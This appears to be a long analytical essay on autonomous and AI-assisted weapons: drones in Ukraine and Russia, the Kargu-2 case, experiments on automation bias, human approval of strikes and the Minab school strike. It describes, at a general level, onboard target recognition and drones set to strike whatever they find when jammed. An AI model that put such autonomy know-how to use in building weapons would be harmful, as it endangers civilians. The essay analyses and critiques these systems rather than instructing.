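Cheap computers have made this widely available. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, compares old and new equipment for a related task, navigating by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground. The unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 25-megahertz processor. A board the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and several Russian drones carry a module of this kind, called Susanin. Similar hardware can run terminal guidance. A more capable computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify objects, which a weapon must do to find its own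 target.

According to the investigation, once a drone carries that computer, removing the operator is a small step that needs no new hardware. Jamming and a shortage of operators give both armies a reason to take it. The investigation adds that large numbers of drones would make up for an error rate as high as 25 percent. That may be true for the attacker, but it doesn't account for the people those errors could harm.

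### What Ukraine and Russia were using by late 2026

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use terminal guidance widely. Russia's Lancet-3 had it by the second half of 2023, although the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that such drones still couldn't distinguish targets by themselves. CSIS estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The Decoder, summarising CSIS's findings, reported that no system then in use in Ukraine handled every step from identification to strike.

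Reports of a later Ukrainian test leave unclear whether the drones chose their own targets. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 tested drones against moving ground targets. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that six of seven companies' systems passed and that the drones could detect and strike targets autonomously. The news item *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), from Центр журналистских расследований, uses a narrower term, *донаведение*, which means terminal guidance, so an operator may still have chosen every target.

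In the largest reported deployment, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, or more than 100 a day, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said that most strikes involved "AI guidance and targeting". The Hornet can reportedly detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but the source didn't say how often it did so without a person first choosing the target.

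The Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, also makes the smaller Bumblebee. *Ukranian Drones* reports that the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, a figure it takes from the manufacturer's own pamphlet. The paper also describes a Bumblebee hitting a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. This is better evidence of accuracy than the number of flights, but it comes from a single attack. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt anyone inside.

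Drones in a group can divide up a mission without choosing the target. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission in which an operator marks an area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and software on two armed drones determines which will attack and when. If the operator has already chosen the position, the software determines only how to carry out the strike.

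### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, is often the first example cited in claims about weapons that search for their own targets. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the previous year, when forces of the Turkish-backed government drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged the retreating troops and their supply convoys. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

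The panel documented the Kargu-2's presence in Libya and described what the weapon could do, but it didn't identify an attack in which the autonomous mode was on or a person whom the drone killed in that mode. Its sentence about the retreating troops also covers remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions. Many news reports nevertheless said that an autonomous drone had killed a person for the first time. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised autonomous features, but its chief executive later said that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

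### Evidence of drones choosing their own targets

A claim about Ukraine has some of the same weaknesses. In June 2026, a report described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, in which Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure, as saying there was no connection to the drones and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed, which seems right because it was two years old and the account came from someone in the industry. If the quotation is accurate, the target profile was extremely broad, and the attack posed no danger to others only if everyone in view was a Russian soldier.

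Even if that test took place, it didn't quickly become routine. In December 2025, OSINTukraine (2025) reported analyst Sergey Sumlenny's view that forces weren't using fully automatic strikes because the front was too chaotic and the drones might hit friendly equipment. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chose targets with no radio link to a pilot, using it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone had not gone into mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*.

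The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and experts who examined it said its code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. There is no comparable evidence for the accounts of Libya or Chasiv Yar.

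The evidence is limited because it comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably a propane tank, so the evidence doesn't suggest that the drone was free to choose targets across a city. Under the test in the US directive, this resembles the borderline cases in which a person selects a group of targets and software selects one of them.

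The deaths also don't seem to have resulted from a mistaken identification. People had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the station's tanks. Better recognition software would not have made that choice of target any safer for the station's customers.

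Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, says that when jamming throws these drones off course, the standard program keeps searching for a target for as long as the drone has fuel, while another program strikes anywhere (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, 2026, summarizing a Financial Times report). Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports that Beskrestnov also says electronic warfare can't bring the drones down or redirect them.

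If that description is right, a drone launched from Russia at a chosen target may instead attack something that no person selected. Its programmers could have made it fly to open ground or disarm itself when lost, but they programmed it to attack. The published accounts don't establish which of the early December strikes happened this way.

### How these errors differ from human ones

In Ukraine, tanks without turrets confused Maven, though a soldier who had only seen intact tanks would still recognise them. Classification software can also give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training pictures. The developers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile say it was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues question that training, and calculate that the frames would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours if played as video. The comparison is a little unfair,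 since carefully chosen stills can vary far more than film does. It matters more whether the pictures include snow, smoke, wrecks and tractors, which the total doesn't show.

An enemy can also find and exploit errors in how a weapon recognises targets. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect US Marines, and the Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box. The software detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking. A human sentry would have noticed an approaching box. An enemy can instead make a harmless object match the target profile, as a decoy does, which endangers anyone nearby.

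Drones that run the same software also share its faults. People make different mistakes, so one crew's error is usually limited to that crew. If each of 1,000 drones on a mission has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking a wrong target, around ten will do so, and the number will almost always be between one and 20. Suppose instead that the drones work perfectly except in one unusual condition, such as the first snowfall, which occurs on 1 percent of missions and makes every drone attack a wrong target. The average is still ten wrong attacks per mission, but 99 missions out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000.

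Testing is much more likely to miss the second kind of fault. A force that runs 50 trial missions has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never meeting the condition that triggers it. Once found, a shared fault is easier to correct because engineers can update every drone at once, except those already in the air.

### Do machines make better decisions because they cannot panic?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin points out that a robot has no need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also doesn't tire, seek revenge or get angry when friends die. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted needlessly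 hitting civilians or destroying their property.

People under stress also misread accurate information. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

The Tornado complicates Arkin's case. The crew that shot it down also fired in self-defence, but they were responding to a false alarm from the machine. Removing that crew would have removed their fear, but the system would still have misclassified the aircraft and would have launched automatically.

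Designers can program a reusable ground robot to hold fire until it has identified its target with confidence, even if it is damaged while waiting. A one-way drone with a few minutes of fuel left cannot be recovered whether or not it attacks, which tempts its designers to set a low threshold for attacking. The programs that Beskrestnov describes direct a lost drone to hit something before its fuel runs out, even though no panic is involved.

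## Does a trained operator catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias has an opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when it is right. Either can lead an officer to approve a strike that kills the driver of a flour lorry. The officer might trust software that has labelled the lorry a rocket launcher, which is automation bias, or dismiss a correct warning that it carries flour, which is algorithm aversion.

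Armed forces rarely publish how often their officers overrule targeting aids, or how often those overrides are correct, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Nearly all of these experiments test errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. Researchers know much less about errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert.

### The West Point experiment

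In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did five easier and five harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

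In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they presented the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

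The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

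The first and third rows measure the same error with different denominators. The first row divides by all rounds, including the half or so in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The third row is the better measure of how often a person lets a machine's error through because it divides by only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the percentages. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

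Those figures probably understate the effect of bad advice, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their initial answers in the test rounds were equally accurate, the AI's advice led about 11 percent of the cadets who were initially right, and 35 percent of the public who were initially right, to switch to a wrong answer.

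The figures for rejecting correct advice look less reliable. If the advice was right in half the rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in about 229 of 258, or 89 percent. The analysis probably counts people as following advice only if they switch to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to count as having rejected good advice. That is more likely than nine in ten people with a wrong answer refusing to correct it. The sample sizes support this reading. The 702 members of the public did 3,510 easier rounds, about 45 percent of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The analysis includes 1,592, so it can't have left out the rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed.

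Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is good evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but weak evidence that they were just as averse to good advice.

It also can't establish why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans overall, while the public leaned the other way. But in the adjusted analysis, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow bad advice, while AI background and practice scores did not. Military training may be the reason, but West Point also selects its students, and the public sample came from nine countries.

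The cadets were students answering a survey, not operators approving strikes. The survey typically took 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit, and more than half of those invited didn't complete it. The public had taken the test three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a working targeting aid is presumably wrong less often. This difference probably makes the operators look better than they would with a working aid, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

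### When people cannot check the answer

Two drone-strike simulations in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) produced far worse results. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

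When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 percent of the time in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's human appearance hardly mattered. Participants changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

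Holbrook and colleagues say that they didn't design the task to resemble military procedure, and their participants were civilians. Participants also had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against. They rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't learn that the robot was guessing. In that position, it isn't foolish to defer to an apparently competent partner. At West Point, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they deferred much less often. Having a guide would explain much of the gap, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that it was the reason.

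### Tests with serving personnel and other experts

A US Navy laboratory published a relevant test about a year before Kahn and colleagues published what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Navy test's participants were also closer to real operators. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel whose jobs included searching sonar images for threats on the seabed. Software circled objects that it classified as the main type of target, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle.

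The sonar operators accepted between 21 and 27 percent of the false cues, depending on the session, and rejected between 17 and 22 percent of the correct ones. They found 79.4 percent of the targets with the software and 78.7 percent without it, so it gave them no measurable help. The Navy keeps the software's accuracy secret, so outsiders can't work out how many errors got through in total. Sonar operators also have reason to accept doubtful cues, since missing a mine is worse than taking another look at a harmless object, whereas officers approving a strike should lean toward rejecting them.

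The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours during the test. Their detection rate did not decline, but by the last session they had become more confident about objects they had wrongly identified as targets. A tired analyst may therefore sound surer of a mistake, which matters when a commander relies on the analyst's stated confidence.

Experience helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, even though they had the whole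 image in front of them.

People may yield just as readily to a human adviser. At West Point, cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many civilians to sacrifice to save soldiers. Advice to minimise total deaths by sacrificing the civilians led 48 percent to change their answer, with almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite.

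That dilemma had no correct answer, and some cadets might have changed their minds simply because someone asked them twice. But officers who approve strikes make similar judgements about acceptable civilian harm, and a recommendation may influence those judgements as well as how the officers identify the target.

Tests of the senior officers who give final approval are harder to find. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but an officer who expresses healthy scepticism on a questionnaire can still miss a wrong target.

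### The Vincennes and the opposite error

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

The crew introduced errors that the machine had not made. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and picked up its civilian transponder code, whereas crew members reported a military one. "Aversion" may be the wrong word, however. The US Navy's investigation attributed the false reports to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, and there is little sign that they distrusted Aegis. The displays also made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because the crew had to compare successive altitude readings.

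A recent US Air Force test also suggests that humans are not always the better judges. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from six companies drew up plans for problems such as protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans, which also took much longer.

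The comparison favoured the machines in some respects. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, one participant had only two years' training, and the 97 percent figure is for the best of the six tools, whose developers had reformatted all the briefing data for it. Drawing up a plan is also a different skill from finding flaws in someone else's. Still, a planner who had replaced the best tool's plan with a new one would usually have made things worse.

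### What can the reviewer see?

Suppose a targeting aid nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a human reviewer must approve every strike. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as a fresh drone video or a report from someone on the ground, rejects 80 of the wrong targets and approves the other 20. A reviewer who reads the same faulty data as the aid rejects only 10 and approves 90.

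The second reviewer needn't be lazy or gullible. The share of errors that a reviewer catches, *c*, is the product of two other shares:

*c* = *v* × *d*,

where *v* is the share of errors that are visible in the reviewer's evidence and *d* is the share of visible errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose the first reviewer's evidence would expose all 100 errors, and this reviewer notices 80 percent of them. If the second reviewer is equally alert but the shared data expose only 12.5 percent of the errors, *c* is 0.125 × 0.8, or 10 percent. Perfect attention would raise it only to 12.5 percent and would still leave 87 or 88 wrong targets.

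The experiments mostly measure *d*. They tested whether the cadets, sonar operators and radiologists would notice the machine's mistake when they had a picture that could expose it. But an officer can carefully read an out-of-date record, of the kind reported in the Minab strike, and find nothing wrong.

Extra layers of approval have the same problem. If two reviewers have independent evidence and each catches 80 percent of the errors they see, they will approve four out of 100 wrong targets. If they rely on the same faulty data, they will approve at least 87, however senior the second reviewer is. The second reviewer may even be less alert than the first because they know a colleague has already approved the target.

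Reviewers also reject valid targets. If they performed like the Navy's sonar operators, they would accept about a quarter of the wrong nominations and reject about a fifth of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, they would approve 25 wrong targets and 720 valid ones. The share of wrong targets would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but reviewers would reject 180 valid targets. A commander who is losing a battle may consider that too many and press reviewers to reject fewer, which would also let more wrong targets through.

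### Training and stated confidence

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, and the cadets' results give it some support, though it is less clear what kind of training is needed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) analysed the full survey of 9,000 adults that included the West Point comparison group. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

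These figures include changes for the better, and very few respondents were near the top of the scale. They also compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person learns more. But they give reason to worry that a short introductory course might leave officers more trusting than no course at all. Practice with faulty recommendations, which the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had largely lacked, seems more promising than lectures about AI.

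A second remedy is to tell the operator how reliable the machine is. The Cipher Brief would require targeting aids to give reasons and confidence scores, so reviewers can focus on doubtful cases. People do respond to such information. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. In their experiment, however, the label was worthless, because they set the correctness of the advice at random regardless of the label. The cadets had no way to know that, so believing the label was reasonable. But the result means that a misleading label would have misled them. A confidence score has the same weakness. A score of 90 percent will mislead reviewers unless about nine in ten identifications with that score are correct.

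Telling operators about a high error rate may make them trust the software less. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers of mine-detection software accept many false alarms to avoid missing a mine, and that these false alarms may lead operators to trust and use the software less. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can also make misplaced trust more likely, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues.

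Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. An analyst could, for instance, study an image before the yellow box appears. That seems worth doing but can't be enough, because their own participants gave an answer first and still changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed.

### Would five seconds be enough?

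*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The rule would make human approval the default and autonomous attack an exception requiring justification.

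ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. It cites a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them and a report on aids for telling friend from foe in combat. The driving study is a doubtful guide to air strikes, because a driver can see the lorry ahead by looking up, while an operator can't tell from looking at a target on a screen that the building became a clinic last year. The West Point participants had seven or ten seconds just to compare three features of one aircraft.

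ARI concedes that judgement needs at least five seconds and that this minimum doesn't guarantee good judgement. It also writes that the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule. Under that rule, one person could lawfully approve 720 attacks an hour, and the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each Lavender name would be four times the minimum. A legal minimum would rule out the most absurdly fast approvals, but a busy headquarters might come to treat it as the normal time.

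A delay helps more when new evidence arrives during the wait, as it probably would have in the Tornado case. According to ARI, that crew had less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute. By the board's figure, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

The later Hornet shootdown shows how an added human step can fail. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would have to act before they could fire. In the Hornet case, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" and either didn't know or didn't remember that they would then fire automatically. More time would have helped only if the officer had understood what the order would do.

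### Workload and independent evidence

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, or one every 50 seconds. The essay recommends capping the number of priority alerts each person receives, and describes human limits as a design constraint rather than a staffing problem, but they seem to be partly both. At three minutes each, 12,000 reviews take 600 hours, which 15 people could do in a 40-hour week. At an hour each, they would take 300 people. An army that says nobody has time to check the results may have decided not to assign enough people.

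Independent evidence has the strongest case for coming first among the remedies, because it is the only one that can expose errors in the data themselves. It is also the slowest remedy and the easiest to get wrong without noticing. For example, two databases that copied the same old entry will agree even if the entry is wrong. The Israeli military had a safeguard of this kind, a two-source rule, which it relaxed at the start of the Gaza war.

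A military can test whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning and auditing how often people overrule the software. But a high approval rate is ambiguous, because reviewers of an excellent aid should approve nearly everything. Airport security services test screeners more directly by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images they examine. A military could similarly put known false targets into the review queue, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a weapon, and count how many the reviewers reject. Some of the planted errors would have to be in the underlying records as well as the labels, or the test would measure only how alert the reviewers were.

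## What does the Minab school strike show about human approval?

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war against Iran, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, and US records still listed the school as a military building. The Pentagon says that human commanders, not software, decide on strikes, which would mean that a person approved this one.

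Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian deaths in war, had identified 157 of the dead by name in its October update, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In March, Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more and state media put it at 168. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final count of 156. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, though some news reports call the school a girls' school.

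The timing made the toll worse because many parents were still on their way when the missiles hit. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes staff phoning parents after learning that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. A surviving teacher put the first missile at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

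### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had once belonged to the base. According to The New York Times, a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

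An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

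The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the database, sent Central Command information about the building, with a code that marked it as a military target. Central Command's officers then created the coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check the DIA's information and update old entries with newer satellite images.

The Decoder also reports that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area were already there, so the images' age alone doesn't explain the mistake. An analyst who studied them closely might have recognised a school, as one apparently did that year. But reviewers who expected a naval base and had no older picture for comparison could easily have missed it.

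The US military also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that work on updating the lists stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. The cuts removed people whose job was to find mistakes like the one in the database, but they can't explain why the database was wrong for years before Hegseth took office. Bryant said officials already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

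### What did the approving commanders know?

In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings of severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were built into the software staff use to develop targets and repeatedly called for a new check.

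If CNN's sources are right, the commanders ignored warnings not to trust a record that didn't identify the building as a school. Ignoring a correct alert looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, although the sources describe haste, not distrust of the software.

Commanders could also have ordered "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether they did. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

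In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. That is easier to believe of a missile launcher that appears in the middle of a battle than of the Minab base, which didn't move and which Albergotti's sources thought had probably been on a target list long before the war. Any rush to review it came from the decision to prepare so many targets for the opening attack.

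The Pentagon has not said who approved the strike or what that person saw. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). His view is an informed guess, and CNN's sources are better evidence because they describe commanders approving the strikes.

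We can't estimate from the Minab strike how often human approval fails, because nobody has published how many wrong targets the same officers rejected. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Approval may therefore work fairly well when the officers have the right information.

### Was AI to blame?

Published accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Bloomberg's September investigation is the fullest, and it cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in a partisan newsletter.

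| Account | Sources | Main causes | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry | Old DIA data that nobody rechecked | Unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
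| Cohen, July | Unnamed sources | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Not discussed |
| Erfan, September, on Bloomberg's investigation | Officials involved in the inquiry | Flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts | Overreliance on AI contributed |

The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role. Overreliance on AI is one of four contributing causes in the newsletter's own summary, and the Pentagon has published no finding that blames AI. Still, Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point than the two from March, because its sources took part in the inquiry, whose report reached Central Command only in April.

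The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because human error and overreliance on AI could describe the same failure. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Maven could have done so because the official database already marked the building as military. Officers might then have taken the recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked the entry. In that case, the software passed on the DIA's error, and people trusted the result too much.

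That sequence is plausible but unproven. The summaries of Bloomberg's work don't show which checks officers left to Maven, or whether anyone would have done those checks by hand in an earlier war.

### What have the inquiries found?

The US military knew early that it had probably hit the school. Cohen reports that within a week, staff had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry had replaced the third stage.

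Central Command restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still ordering strikes may not have learned from them. As of 26 November, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings. After a 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the Minab strike and later doubted that any report could be conclusive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

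In a September report, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

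The finding about the point of impact is consistent with the faulty database account, since the missiles went where people had aimed them. The legal question remains open to argument. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) addressed it in November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, still working from the available evidence.

### Would the strike have happened without AI?

Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had systems like Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and they ordered the strike. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff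 were spread thin.

So removing AI would have left the wrong entry in the database, and a person might not have caught it. Removing AI might still have changed the outcome by slowing the campaign. If one entry in 500 is wrong and reviewers catch none of these errors, a force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will hit two wrong sites on average, while a force that strikes 100 will average one wrong site for every five such first days.

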